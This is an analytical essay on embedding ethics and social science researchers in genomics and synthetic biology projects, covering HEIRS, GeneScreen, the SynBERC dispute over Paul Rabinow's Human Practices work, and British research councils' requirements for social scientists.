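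A year is a short time to look for discrimination, since someone might not apply for life insurance or change jobs for a decade. And the people most afraid of discrimination may have avoided the study. Karabin and colleagues criticize HEIRS for not examining the views of people who declined screening. The officials who wrote the call had asked for qualitative as well as quantitative measures, and for efforts to learn why people refused. But under the 2001 protocol, the first questionnaire went to patients who had volunteered to give blood, and the longer one to some of those patients. The reassuring results therefore came from people who had already agreed to a test.

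Karabin and colleagues count the later recommendations against screening the general population as a real effect of the embedded research. I think the surveys deserve less credit than this suggests. The recommendations date from 2005 and 2006, while NHLBI's *Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening Study (HEIRS)* gives the study period as January 2000 to January 2006, so one came out before the study ended. The recommendations also went against the survey results. Patients generally accepted screening and did not report discrimination, which the HEIRS scientists took as support for going further with genetic medicine.

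### GeneScreen and "real-time" ethics

Ethics researchers had a much better position in a later project, GeneScreen, which the Center for Genomics and Society at the University of North Carolina (UNC) ran from 2013 to 2018. The project studied whether to screen healthy adults for rare but preventable genetic conditions. According to UNC's *GeneScreen*, the researchers asked which genes to test, whom to test and how, and planned a pilot with 1,000 people. They also asked what recommendations they could make "for and against" such screening, a question that HEIRS had left largely to optional side projects.

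Conley, Prince and colleagues (2020), in *Is Real-Time ELSI Realistic?*, describe working inside GeneScreen from initial design to conclusion. They wanted to know whether ELSI researchers could contribute to genomics while it was happening, instead of criticizing it afterward. They served on the project's working groups, recorded the meetings for later analysis, and interviewed participants at the end.

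One of these groups chose the genes. The choice mattered because a positive result can lead a healthy person to have surgery, or years of checkups, for a disease she might never develop. *Which Results to Return*, by Lázaro-Muñoz, Conley and colleagues, follows the selection committee through seven one-hour meetings. A medical geneticist chaired the committee, and its members included specialists in bioethics, law, anthropology and nursing. Three of the article's authors were members.

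The committee borrowed a scoring system from an earlier UNC study. Members gave each gene up to three points on each of five criteria: the severity of the disease, the likelihood of serious harm, the effectiveness of the available intervention, its acceptability to patients, and the quality of the evidence. The earlier study had used the system to pick 168 genes to check in patients whose DNA it was already sequencing for another reason. Some GeneScreen members thought a program that looks for problems in healthy people needed a stricter standard. The committee considered only genes that had scored at least 11 out of 15, which left 41, and eventually chose 17.

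Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues point out that no research supported the stricter standard. Patients in the earlier study also lacked symptoms of the additional diseases, so the harms and benefits for them might have been much the same. The scores also involved judgment. When a gene could cause several diseases, the committee had to choose which one to score, and that choice largely determined the rest of the gene's score. It usually chose the worst disease, but for the BRCA genes it chose breast cancer, although one member argued that ovarian cancer was worse. Members noticed and discussed the inconsistency but did not settle on a clear reason for it.

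HFE, the hemochromatosis gene, was among the 17. It received only one point for likelihood, which meant a 5 to 24 percent chance of serious harm, but full marks for the evidence and for a simple intervention, a yearly blood check. The committee included ethicists, and it still chose to screen healthy adults for hemochromatosis, although expert bodies had advised against screening the general population for it. The choice is compatible with that advice because a pilot is meant to find out whether screening does more good than harm.

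Conley and colleagues report that they took a full part in the project and were able to make the ELSI perspective heard, but were mostly "tolerated guests". They could identify "only a few examples" in which they had changed the direction of the genomic or public health work, or in which careful deliberation had confirmed that the existing plan was right.

They counted a confirmed plan as a success, so they can't explain the short list by saying that the scientists' plans were already good. If ELSI objections had regularly been seriously considered and rejected on the merits, the list would have been longer.

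They blame their exclusion on gaps in knowledge, biases about what counts as knowledge, and the pressures of time and money, and do not think anyone intended it. On a gene selection committee, for example, a lawyer who doubts that a variant is dangerous enough to include might have to argue, in an hour-long meeting, with a geneticist who knows the literature far better.

In answer to the question in their title, they say that real-time ELSI faces significant barriers, though they do not call it impossible. I find the account credible, partly because it is unflattering to people who had spent years on the project and had good reason to report that they had made a difference. It is also discouraging, because GeneScreen was a favorable setting for ethics researchers. A center devoted to genomics and society ran it, and ELSI issues were its main subject. Ethics researchers in a consortium that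 clinicians run for clinical purposes will probably find it harder to make a difference.

### Whether embedding narrowed the questions

Karabin and colleagues attribute the limits of embedded work to its history. In their account, embedding grew out of the fights over the working group in the 1990s. ELSI researchers then joined projects whose goals others had set. Their research narrowed to what happened to patients in the clinic, and surveys displaced more philosophical work. Under these conditions, a researcher could help improve a screening program but could not effectively ask whether it should exist.

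Ethics was one aim among several in HEIRS, whereas it was the main purpose of the cystic fibrosis studies of the early 1990s. This contrast suggests that who defines a study's purpose may matter more than whether the ethicist is inside it. GeneScreen complicates that argument, because its purpose too was to examine ethical, legal and social issues, but its embedded researchers still struggled to change the science.

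The evidence that topics narrowed is strong, since the HEIRS call lists them. *Ethical Responsibility Very Often Gets Drowned Out*, an interview study of ten genome scientists and ten ELSI scholars, suggests what may have been neglected. The scientists had all published on the genetics of intelligence or educational attainment, close to the subject that Francis Collins had ruled out of scope for the working group. Only three of the scientists had collaborated directly with an ELSI scholar, and none of those three mentioned seeking one out. One scientist said his research did not involve human subjects, because researchers in his field usually analyze data that large biobanks have already collected. Another said her grants did not require her to consider ELSI perspectives.

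Ten people are too few to represent a whole field, but their answers fit the pattern Karabin and colleagues describe. Funders place ethicists in studies that have patients, but scientists can do some of the most politically sensitive work in genetics with a data set and a computer. The gunman who murdered ten Black people in a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 cited several genomic studies as evidence of white superiority.

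The argument about method is weaker. According to Dolan and colleagues, reviewers in 2000 had already noticed that the ELSI program funded very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses, and they thought the NIH's standard research grant might be responsible. Researchers used those grants for their own projects, so the shortage existed before embedding became common. The loss of the policy role also came before HEIRS. Embedding therefore did not create these limits, though it may have made them harder to escape.

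### The case for working inside

Critics who stay outside have also had limited success. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics published a list of genes that laboratories should check whenever they sequence a patient's genome for clinical purposes. Critics complained that the process had not been deliberative or inclusive enough, and that its broad criteria could have justified a much longer list. Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues recount that clinicians and researchers kept using the list. The scoring system that GeneScreen later adopted was partly a response to the criticism, but the college had already chosen its genes by the time the critics objected.

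The researchers inside GeneScreen could raise objections while the committee was still choosing genes. They also learned things an outsider could not have learned from the final list of 17, such as why the committee never considered 127 of the 168 candidates. They published what they saw so that other projects could use it, whether or not they had persuaded the geneticists of anything.

HEIRS may offer an example of a practical change. In the 1998 call, officials told applicants to refer patients elsewhere for treatment, which the research program would not fund. By 2001 the protocol also said that the field centers were committed to providing follow-up care for patients without adequate insurance. The ELSI researchers may or may not have been behind this commitment. But someone who helps write a protocol can make this sort of change, while a journal article published after the study would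 have come too late for those patients.

The genome institute treated HEIRS as a model for later work. It placed ELSI researchers in the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics network (eMERGE), which ran from 2007 to 2023, and in the Clinical Sequencing Evidence-Generating Research consortium (CSER), which ran from 2011 to 2023. The UNC study that supplied GeneScreen's scoring system was part of CSER. eMERGE investigators returned genetic results to participants and added the results to their medical records, and *Ethical conflicts in translational genetic research* (2020) examines the ethical problems they encountered. Karabin and colleagues write that the institute now often requires an embedded ELSI team in large collaborative projects.

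A requirement to include ethicists brings them into projects that would not otherwise look for them, but it can also lead scientists to seek little more than an ethicist's name. *Examining Embeddedness* (Reardon, Fullerton and Lee, 2022) reports that scientists often ask ELSI researchers to participate in name only, or near the end of writing a proposal, when there is little left to influence. But some of the genome scientists in the interview study had approached ethicists who were interested but too busy to collaborate.

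All three of these critics also helped write the history by Karabin and colleagues, and one of them, Stephanie Fullerton, had coauthored a 2010 article on ethical issues in eMERGE. So some of the sharpest objections to embedding come from people who have experienced it. Working with these consortia has evidently not stopped them from criticizing the arrangement in public, which counts against the simplest version of the co-optation charge.

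Marginalization is harder to rule out. Karabin and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Simon Outram and colleagues, which says that embedded ELSI researchers occupy a "peculiar and uncomfortable position". Funders ask them both to help bring genomic medicine into clinics and to anticipate and address the social problems it may cause. Suppose a researcher finds that few poor patients will be able to afford treatment after a positive test. As a member of the team, she should help recruit more of these patients because the study needs a diverse sample, but she may think the team should not offer them the test yet.

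Outram and colleagues call this position "inherently contradictory and troubling", although they also see opportunities in it. In its 2020 strategy, the genome institute expanded the critical half of the job by urging scientists to reckon with systematic injustice and make the benefits of genomics available to everyone. Karabin and colleagues object that embedded researchers now have to help govern the science with little power to do so.

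## The anthropologists at the SynBERC synthetic biology center

Synthetic biologists redesign living cells to do useful things, such as make drugs or fuel. They hope to make the process as predictable as electrical engineering, with standard biological parts that anyone can order and combine.

In 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to fund the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), led by the University of California, Berkeley, with partners including MIT and Harvard. In her *New York Times* article *Lab Fight Raises U.S. Security Issues* (2011), Jennifer Gollan reports that the grant was about $23.3 million and that, as a condition, the center had to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its own work.

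Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, worked at SynBERC with Gaymon Bennett, who had previously worked on the ethics of stem cell research. At the time, ethics researchers in genomic medicine were joining studies whose questions others had already chosen. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to help choose the questions. Formally, they were well placed to do so, because Rabinow led one of SynBERC's four research divisions, or "thrusts", which he named Human Practices. The other three covered biological parts, the devices that engineers would make from those parts, and the cells that would house the devices.

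### What "human practices" meant

Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, objected to the genome project's approach to ethics, in which ethicists considered the social consequences of the science after scientists had done it. They wanted to work beside the biologists from the start, so that they could notice problems as they arose and help redirect the research while it could still change. Under this arrangement, which they called collaboration, the biologists would have to adjust their "basic work habits" as well as listen to advice.

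One argument was that nobody could list the problems of a new field in advance, so a commission that wrote one report and disbanded would miss most of them. *Bio-fabrication*, Bennett's doctoral dissertation (2011), adds that governments were funding synthetic biology because they expected it to help with medical, environmental and economic problems. Since changing society was the purpose of the research, it made little sense to call these changes "implications".

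Neither Rabinow nor Bennett opposed synthetic biology. They criticized Leon Kass, the first chair of the President's Council on Bioethics, for wanting to settle what is valuable about human life before looking at the science and then to defend it against scientists. They had no objection in principle to altering DNA. They defended the best-known project of SynBERC's director, Jay Keasling, who had engineered microbes to help produce the antimalarial drug artemisinin. Some public health experts worried that overuse of the drug would breed resistant parasites. Rabinow and Bennett thought this criticism was fair, and reported that the biologists accepted it and were trying to make the drug suitable for combining with others.

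Rabinow and Bennett hoped to invent ethical "equipment", their term for a practice that connects factual claims, emotions and moral aims. They illustrated it with the rules that protect research subjects. Those rules combine a claim that people are autonomous, outrage at past abuses, and a determination to prevent more. In the Tuskegee study, for example, doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The resulting practices, such as consent procedures and review boards, now shape the daily work of medical researchers. Rabinow and Bennett wanted something comparable for synthetic biology, but admitted that they did not yet know what form it would take.

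The anthropologists had three design principles. *Emergence* meant staying alert to unpredictable problems. *Flourishing*, a translation of the Greek word for a good life, meant asking whether research contributes to well-being, broadly understood to include courage, friendship and justice. *Remediation* meant turning a vague difficulty into a problem that people can work on. For instance, unease about a public database of DNA parts might become a question about who should be able to download which sequences. The principles are sensible, but a biologist could agree with all three and still not know which experiment to change.

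### What the group produced

OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab*, a page on a wiki for biology laboratories, describes some of the group's work. One line of research dealt with ethics and another with "ontology", meaning the kinds of things that biologists were bringing into existence. The group also wrote a response to a draft report on how to govern synthetic genomics. In fall 2007 it taught an undergraduate course in which students wrote papers on malaria, biofuels, intellectual property and tumor-killing bacteria.

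The page also has a glossary for colleagues. Its entry on ethics includes the questions of what it means to be a scientist today and how work on health or energy adds up to "more than careerism and stock options". Biologists could easily have taken that as an accusation.

Security became the most contentious subject. In their 2007 paper, Rabinow and Bennett criticized reports on governing the field for treating its dangers as matters of safety, which engineers could handle with technical safeguards. They thought these safeguards would do too little against someone who intended harm, and that the internet had made the necessary knowledge easier to get. They argued that national regulation could not keep up with either problem, and called for new frameworks based on "vigilant observation, forward thinking, and adaptation".

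This diagnosis was more specific than the remedy. In *Human Practices*, a set of slides on the National Academies' website, Rabinow proposed moving toward a "venue" for ethics and security in synthetic biology. One slide gave the metric as a single word, "Flourishing", without the way of measuring it that an engineer would expect.

### The change of leadership and the resignations

In March 2010 the NSF criticized SynBERC's work on security and risk, some of which it found "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental". According to Gollan, the NSF seemed to partly blame Rabinow, whom the center had paid about $723,000 over five years. The NSF concluded that "a change in leadership will be necessary to facilitate significant progress".

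Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced him. Endy had helped lead the early work at MIT on a public registry of standard biological parts. He knew the policy questions, having coauthored the report on synthetic genomics to which Rabinow's group had responded, but he was also a leading advocate of the field that SynBERC had given him the job of examining.

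*Tücken der interdisziplinären Zusammenarbeit* (2013), Anne Bundschuh's review of the pair's later book in the German magazine *Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst*, dates Rabinow's removal to March 2010. She may have treated the recommendation and the replacement as one event.

Rabinow stayed at the center as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also gave up their positions there. The dispute became public that October, when Gollan's article appeared.

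### Rabinow's account and the center's reply

Rabinow told Gollan that he had used internal memos, published papers and private conversations with Keasling to propose practical ways to improve security and disaster preparedness. The center had largely ignored his proposals. He said he had resigned because SynBERC's scientists were indifferent to their responsibility to the society that paid for their work. "It had begun to worry me how profoundly irresponsible these guys are," he said.

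Rabinow mainly feared the misuse of DNA made to order. Public databases hold the sequences, and companies will synthesize them for customers. US law prohibited the transfer of dangerous microbes and toxins, but he thought that a hacker or rogue scientist could order several harmless-looking pieces of DNA and assemble a deadly virus from them. He said the companies had no way to tell what the pieces would become. Anthony Stavrianakis, one of the students who resigned, wrote to Gollan that SynBERC could not truthfully claim that everything was under control.

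Keasling replied that Rabinow had not done his job and had failed at "actively communicating what he wanted to do and actively carrying them out". He said that synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently, and he called the idea of a terrorist ordering and customizing DNA from a company "kind of far-fetched". SynBERC argued that its researchers posed no new threat because they used the same kinds of DNA and proteins that biologists had used since the 1970s.

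Kevin Costa, the center's administrative director, gave a milder version. He said that officials had always wanted to carry out security proposals but that nobody had championed them, "whether it be Jay Keasling or Paul Rabinow". By his account, the biologists expected Rabinow to lead, while he was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa complained that Rabinow had never written a practical handbook that scientists and companies could understand, or given the center's industry partners the advice they requested on how to talk to the public after a disaster.

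Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan for the public was not his responsibility. An NSF spokeswoman declined to discuss the disagreement or the foundation's reasons for wanting a new leader.

### How well the two accounts hold up

Both men could be telling the truth, because Rabinow may have sent Keasling many recommendations that no biologist could have put into practice. Gollan's article does not quote the memorandums, so readers cannot tell from it whether the recommendations were practical.

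The strongest evidence in the center's favor comes from Rabinow's own group. Bennett concedes in his dissertation that the first phase of Human Practices failed to meet the expectations of SynBERC's administrators, its biologists, the NSF and the anthropologists themselves. He attributes this to differences in authority and status and also to the "trained capacities and incapacities of the biologists and social scientists alike". Rabinow supervised the dissertation, and Bennett dedicated it to him and Stavrianakis, so Bennett had no motive to exaggerate the group's failings.

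The 2007 paper also gives some support to the NSF's complaint about observation, since Rabinow and Bennett hoped in it that "engaged observation" would contribute to the science. But they also promised to help redirect scientific practice. Bennett's dissertation, Gollan's article and the 2007 paper do not identify a SynBERC experiment or protocol that changed because of the anthropologists' work.

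*Designing Human Practices* (Rabinow and Bennett, 2012) is a book-length account of the experiment and, in its publisher's words, "ultimately, its rejection". Bundschuh, drawing on the book, notes that everyone at the center took for granted that the social scientists would learn the biology, while the biologists felt no need to learn anything in return. Rabinow and Bennett conclude that collaboration across such large differences in power will almost certainly fail unless something fundamental changes.

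Balmer and Bulpin, two British researchers who admired the project and liked the book, wrote in their review that the slim volume demands familiarity with several difficult thinkers and with the group's own working papers. They report that some synthetic biologists called it deliberately obscure, and that others thought it undignified to make embarrassing private matters public. They also fault Rabinow and Bennett for ignoring much of what sociologists of science had already written about such collaborations. If sympathetic specialists struggled to follow the argument, Costa's complaint about the missing handbook becomes more believable, though a scholarly book differs from a memorandum to a director.

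Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, takes Rabinow's side. He writes that the biologists met the pair's concerns with dismissal, disinterest and sometimes open hostility, and he calls Rabinow's removal "mysterious and largely unexplained". That goes too far, because the NSF did give a reason, even if it later refused to elaborate. Gollan's article, which Sharp cites, quotes the foundation's criticism of the security research and its call for new leadership.

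But the center's account also has a serious weakness. Costa said that officials wanted to act on security and lacked only a leader, and he named Keasling as one of the people who could have championed the proposals and had not. Yet Keasling, the center's director, had dismissed Rabinow's central worry as far-fetched. A director who believes that is unlikely to spend much money or staff time on the danger, however clearly someone explains it to him.

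The parties had also never agreed on what Rabinow was supposed to do. Gollan writes that the center hired him to evaluate the security and ethical consequences of its research and report to its top administrators. Observation would be a reasonable way to do that job. But the NSF wanted him to develop something, the companies wanted help with public relations, and he wanted to change how biologists thought about their work. Balmer and Bulpin note that others at SynBERC kept expecting the familiar kind of ELSI research, which Rabinow and Bennett had openly rejected. A narrower job description might have disappointed the anthropologists, but it would have made it possible to judge whether they had done the job.

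In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, a later article mainly about his time in another laboratory, Stavrianakis writes that a collaboration is worthwhile if it lets both sides name a problem or do something that neither could before. The SynBERC collaboration failed that test. He also warns against explaining such failures by personality, as Keasling did, or by treating science and anthropology as incompatible from the outset.

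The critics were clearly marginalized rather than co-opted. Rabinow called his hosts irresponsible in a national newspaper, which a co-opted critic would not do. The NSF could require SynBERC to have a critic, and could press for a different one, but nothing in Gollan's account suggests that Keasling had to answer the memorandums. The critics' most public intervention came after they had resigned from the center.

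### Bennett's second attempt, at the BIOFAB

Bennett tried again in a related facility while the SynBERC dispute was still going on. From January 2010 to March 2011 he directed Human Practices at the International Open Facility Advancing Biotechnology (the BIOFAB). Its researchers wanted to find out whether they could design and mass-produce standard genetic parts that worked together reliably.

Bennett agreed to spend the first six months building the organization's capacity for "ethical self-reflection and strategic orientation". The two directors wanted this to become a routine program with a practical connection to their goals. They discussed it with him at several meetings before the facility opened, but according to Bennett they never had a clear idea of what it would look like. One director said publicly that Bennett's role was to keep the bioengineers "from slipping into nerd rapture".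 The other said privately that he wanted Bennett around because "it was useful", but didn't explain how.

By working inside the BIOFAB, Bennett learned that the biologists with the skills to standardize genetic parts were also the least ready to commit themselves to the facility's vision. Its public statements would not have revealed this. The biologists knew that other scientists doubted the seriousness of the undertaking, and they had to do difficult experiments for it while keeping some distance from its claims. This finding is valuable to anyone deciding whether to believe a new field's promises, but it is less clear that it helped the BIOFAB.

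He eventually left, and in the dissertation he argued for what he called an "ethics of exit". He argued that an ethicist who cannot change the conditions of her work may have to refuse them and leave. Otherwise, in his view, her presence helps confirm the story that technical progress leads to prosperity and health, and that the ethicist's job is to reassure the public.

Bennett's experience at the BIOFAB does not settle whether Rabinow was right that the problem lay in the relations of power. The same trouble arose there under different managers, as it would if biologists will not treat ethicists as equals. But Bennett brought the same method and vocabulary, and much the same expectations, to both SynBERC and the BIOFAB, so the trouble could equally have arisen because this version of ethics was hard for biologists to use. A team using a different method under similar conditions would provide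 a better test.

When SynBERC's research director expressed regret that Human Practices had not succeeded at either place, Bennett "vehemently disagreed". In his view, the purpose of an experiment was to learn, and the anthropologists had met difficulties, diagnosed them and learned how to design the next one. He had expected poor odds from the beginning. This is a fair defense of the project as anthropology, but it would not have satisfied someone who was counting on the group to make a laboratory safer, because by Bennett's criterion even a complete refusal by the biologists could count as a success.

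### The program under Endy and Palmer

After Rabinow's removal, the division dropped the word "human" from its name and became Practices. *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, a 2013 conference abstract by Megan Palmer and her Stanford bioengineering colleague Endy, describes a program to train the center's researchers in safety, security and intellectual property. Palmer and Endy asked the researchers what interested them about the wider effects of their work and what they were unsure about. They wanted scientists, companies and government partners to work out their own responsibilities for governing biotechnology.

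This was easier for a biologist to accept than a request to rethink the good life. But as in the consultant model, the researchers could raise only the problems they had noticed, and Rabinow complained that they had not taken the most serious problems seriously.

The program grew into a Policy and Practices group. Its subjects were biosafety and biosecurity, environmental uses and regulation, ownership and sharing, and the training of future leaders, according to *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)* from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which took over much of the center's work when NSF funding ended in 2016. The center also built a partnership with nearly 50 companies, nonprofits and industry associations.

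Three former SynBERC investigators, Oye, Palmer and Evans (2019), call the center "integrated but unequal" in *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects*, a memo to a new NSF program. They compare it with the NSF's separate centers for studying nanotechnology and society, where social scientists had large budgets and chose their own topics. Those researchers worked far from the laboratories, so they learned about new developments too late to influence them. The social scientists at SynBERC had less money and freedom but knew what the biologists were planning.

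The memo credits SynBERC with research on practical problems, including gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), the use of engineered organisms to make opiates, human gene editing, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The social scientists also worked on managing risk within the center and in iGEM, an international competition in which student teams build biological systems.

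The work on DNA screening vindicates Rabinow on one point, that the danger was worth studying. In 2011 he warned that companies could not tell what their customers would make from the DNA they ordered, and Keasling doubted that terrorists would go to such trouble. Eight years later, SynBERC's own investigators listed the subject among the field's key governance challenges. The work also suggests that people at the center could do useful work on the danger once they approached it as a policy problem and involved companies and regulators.

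The later program was probably more useful to SynBERC and its partners, but the memo is weak evidence of how much difference the program made. It describes its writers' own work and lists the topics they studied, without showing which laboratory procedures or company policies changed afterward. Palmer and Endy had said they would examine their programs' failures as well as their successes, but their abstract gives no results.

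Endy's leadership does not fully explain the team's achievements either. The memo covers the center's full ten years, including Rabinow's time, and relations with biologists, companies and regulators took years of dedicated effort to develop, according to the memo. The share of NSF money going to social science and the humanities also rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent. A team with more time and money should be expected to achieve more.

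Even with a quarter of the funds, the social scientists had to raise money elsewhere. To gain credibility inside the center, they relied heavily on SynBERC's industrial advisers, who understood why risk and regulation mattered. This was a clever way to influence biologists who might have ignored an anthropologist. But a company that wants to sell an engineered microbe has much more reason to care about safety rules and public trust than to ask whether the microbe is worth making.

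The program's questions therefore became less critical. Rabinow and Bennett had treated it as an open question whether synthetic biology contributes to a good life at all. Their successors mostly asked how to develop it responsibly. As far as the memo and Gollan's article show, neither team stopped or delayed a project.

Still, Oye and colleagues, whom SynBERC had hosted, recommend changes. They would keep social scientists inside large biology projects but give them more autonomy and money, closer to what the nanotechnology centers had. They want a social scientist or humanities scholar to help lead each project from the first proposal, including its research design and budget, and to help formulate its questions. They also want social scientists on the NSF teams that inspect such centers, and want scientists and social scientists to report to those teams together. They add that funders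 should expect lasting tension over whether the social research is relevant. Rabinow had sought much the same standing in 2006, and these proposals would have given him some formal means of getting it.

The quarrel also affected social scientists in Britain, some of whom were adopting and revising the idea of experimental collaboration. Balmer and Bulpin report that the failure at SynBERC made their own negotiations with biologists harder. Scientists had begun to use Rabinow's name as shorthand for their worries about letting social scientists in.

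## Social scientists in British synthetic biology

British biologists who worried about working with social scientists often had little choice, because their funders insisted on it. In May 2008 the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the country's largest public funder of non-medical biology, announced seven university networks to develop synthetic biology. Stothart (2008) reported in *It starts with one BioBrick* that four research councils would together pay £900,000 and that every network would include social scientists "to help examine ethical issues and to gauge public perceptions". Nigel Brown, a BBSRC director, blamed the earlier backlash against genetically modified (GM) food on a failure to raise the ethical issues early enough, so that "the science developed ahead of the ethical and social discussion".

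The first grants were small. Times Higher Education's *Grant winners* lists £188,180 for Edinburgh's network and £107,362 for Durham's. The grants paid for meetings and workshops because the councils thought it was too early to fund research. But the requirement set a precedent for many of the larger programs that followed. By 2016, British public bodies had put about £300 million into the field. Centers met the expectation in different ways. Warwick's, described in *WISB* (2016), planned to handle ethical and social questions mainly through partnerships with other centers and a department at the University of Copenhagen.

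### What the scientists wanted from them

Jane Calvert works in science and technology studies, a field that examines how scientists and engineers produce knowledge and how politics and money affect their work. In 2008 researchers at Edinburgh approached her and her colleagues because they needed social scientists to name on their network proposal. In *A Place for Science and Technology Studies*, Calvert (2023) writes that she accepted because she was curious about engineers who hoped to make living cells predictable. Her hosts and their funders expected her to work on bioethics or regulation, or to hold events to reassure the public. None of that required her to know what happened at the bench, and she did not begin a laboratory study until 2015.

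Many of her colleagues had similar trouble. *Taking Roles in Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (Balmer, Calvert and colleagues, 2015) pooled the experiences of ten social scientists who had tried to collaborate with synthetic biologists and engineers. Like Rabinow and Bennett, they wanted to get beyond the ELSI model. The same ten people wrote a sequel, *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations* (2016), which puts their combined involvement at more than 48 researcher-years. All of that experience comes from the social scientists' side of the collaboration.

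The group's papers, and a book by three of its members about a project at the University of Sheffield, describe several roles that scientists gave them or that they tried to take:

- The *representative of the public* tells scientists what lay people think.
- The *foreteller* predicts the harm a technology might do, often because a funder has asked for somebody to do so.
- The *nay-sayer* criticizes the project from outside.
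- The *yes-man* gets on board with the project's aims.
- The *mediator* helps the different parties to a project understand each other.
- The *co-producer of knowledge* helps shape the research as an equal.

Most of the social scientists wanted to be co-producers but seldom were. The Sheffield project, which began in 2009, tried to bring synthetic biology into the water and sewage industry. *This is the synthetic biology that is* (Liu, 2017), a review of the book, reports that some of the scientists were confused to find sociologists in their workspaces. They thought the sociologists should speak for the public, communicate with it, or mediate between the academics and the companies. The sociologists admit that they never quite became co-producers. They also advised a struggling student team in a synthetic biology competition, and concluded that they had encouraged "a more cynical attitude"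 and a sense that nothing could change.

Two of Calvert's grants show how a role could limit what a social scientist was able to say. One was a large project to build shared infrastructure for synthetic biology. Its leaders wrote the application in a rush and, without consulting the social scientists, assigned them a work package called "Innovation, Impact, and Exploitation", which meant helping the science reach the market. A person with that job can suggest ways to sell a product faster but has no obvious occasion to ask whether doing so is a good idea. Calvert and her colleagues got the title changed to "Responsible Innovation, Translation, and Commercialization", so that they could study commercialization instead of carrying it out.

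The other grant was for an international effort to build a synthetic yeast genome. Calvert and her colleague Emma Frow joined early and planned to study how the project combined deliberate design with letting cells evolve. The only place for this in the proposal was a two-page ethics section, which also had to fit a bioethicist's plans and a statement about complying with regulations. A scientific reviewer then complained that the project needed "periodic open discussions with the public", and some of the scientists expected Calvert and Frow to run them. The two refused because the budget was too small to do it properly. This put the whole grant at risk, but the funder awarded it anyway. Calvert and Frow had some bargaining power, but they had to use it to defend their own role in the project.

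### Marris's argument about fear of the public

Claire Marris, another of the ten, thinks these misunderstandings have a common cause. In *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (2015), she argues that scientific institutions promoted ethics research and public engagement because they feared that the public would be afraid of synthetic biology, which she calls "synbiophobia-phobia". If she is right, the people who hired critics mainly wanted help winning public acceptance.

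Her most direct evidence is a 2009 planning document from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the field's two main funders. In its list of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, the council named public fears as the main threat and warned that they "may obstruct research in this field", as had happened with GM. Other records from that year support her. The Foundation for Science and Technology (2009) reported that participants at a meeting generally agreed that social science had a vital role in "ensuring the success of natural science". Slides that the foundation published from the meeting linked the "obligatory involvement of social science" to a perception that distrust would undermine the field's opportunities.

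Marris also argues that fear affected what the institutions heard when they did consult people. In 2010 BBSRC and EPSRC commissioned a public dialogue in which 129 people met in groups three times, for 14 hours in total. The organizers summarized the discussions as five questions: what the research was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what they stood to gain, what other effects it might have, and how they could be sure of their judgment.

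Marris takes these as questions about who sets the research agenda and on what basis. In her account, the institutions took them as a request for tighter safety rules and for scientists to show their good intentions. Researchers then felt more pressure to advertise grand social benefits and say little about profit, which she thinks made people more suspicious.

She also describes, less systematically, how officials chose which campaigners to talk to. She heard people propose Oxfam as a sympathetic charity because they assumed it would welcome cheaper malaria drugs from engineered yeast. But Oxfam had already argued that making such drugs easier to get, without proper diagnosis and supervision, was a "dangerous distraction" from investing in community health.

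The best-documented case is a government plan for the field. David Willetts, then the science minister, appointed a group of researchers and business people to write it, and they first met in November 2011. Calvert and Marris joined three months later, after the chair realized that the group lacked some kinds of expertise. The group asked them to work on a chapter called "Acceptability". They persuaded the group to retitle it "Responsible Research and Innovation", and got a passage included saying that managing risks would not be enough unless the innovations brought clear public benefits or solved problems better than the alternatives.

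When the plan came out in 2012, someone had added a prominent "Public acceptability" subheading to that page. The executive summary reduced the chapter to awareness, training and following regulations. The short list of recommendations mentioned responsibility only in the advice to "accelerate technology responsibly to market". Marris writes that their contribution was "essentially erased". The plan led to the release of more than £100 million for synthetic biology.

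That is a little too strong, because the passage survived. It was also worded as a statement about what would "lead to broad public acceptability", so the editor who added the subheading had some excuse. But Calvert and Marris had changed only the chapter. The summary, which is what a busy minister would read, left out the passage's main condition, that the products should be worth having.

### What a funder could say in reply

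The funders' defenders could point to the GM controversy, which was real. Volker ter Meulen, who led a synthetic biology working group for the world's science academies, argued that exaggerated fears of GM had produced overcautious regulation and blocked innovation. On that view, a funder would be negligent to ignore the risk of a repeat. Marris mainly disputes the assumption that people object because they don't understand the science. She cites American surveys in which respondents became slightly more negative about synthetic biology after reading a short description of it and its possible risks and benefits. This is decent evidence that information alone does not win people over, but the result is not very surprising, since the description included risks.

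Some social scientists also disagree with Marris. Joyce Tait, the only social scientist on the government's Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, argued that one coalition of campaigners had an ideological view of the technology with little relation to evidence. Tait thinks companies can negotiate with people who have interests at stake, but that conflicts over values are much harder to settle. Marris replies that scientific institutions have values too, which they present as facts about progress.

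The councils also made real changes after the dialogue. In its response, BBSRC (2010) announced plans to train researchers in ethical and social awareness and to review how it monitored the ethical issues its research raised. BBSRC's later list of the dialogue's effects includes material for researchers featuring the five questions, and a commitment by EPSRC to promote responsible innovation. But the material for researchers partly confirms Marris's complaint, because it put the questions to individual scientists, when the participants may have wanted answers from the people who decide what to fund.

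Pei, Gaisser and Schmidt (2012), in *Synthetic biology in the view of European public funding organisations*, interviewed officials at funding bodies in six countries in 2009 and judged that only Britain had a funding scheme that successfully integrated scientists with ELSI researchers. They did not interview the social scientists, however. Their finding shows that money and people were in place, which is compatible with everything Calvert says about what happened next.

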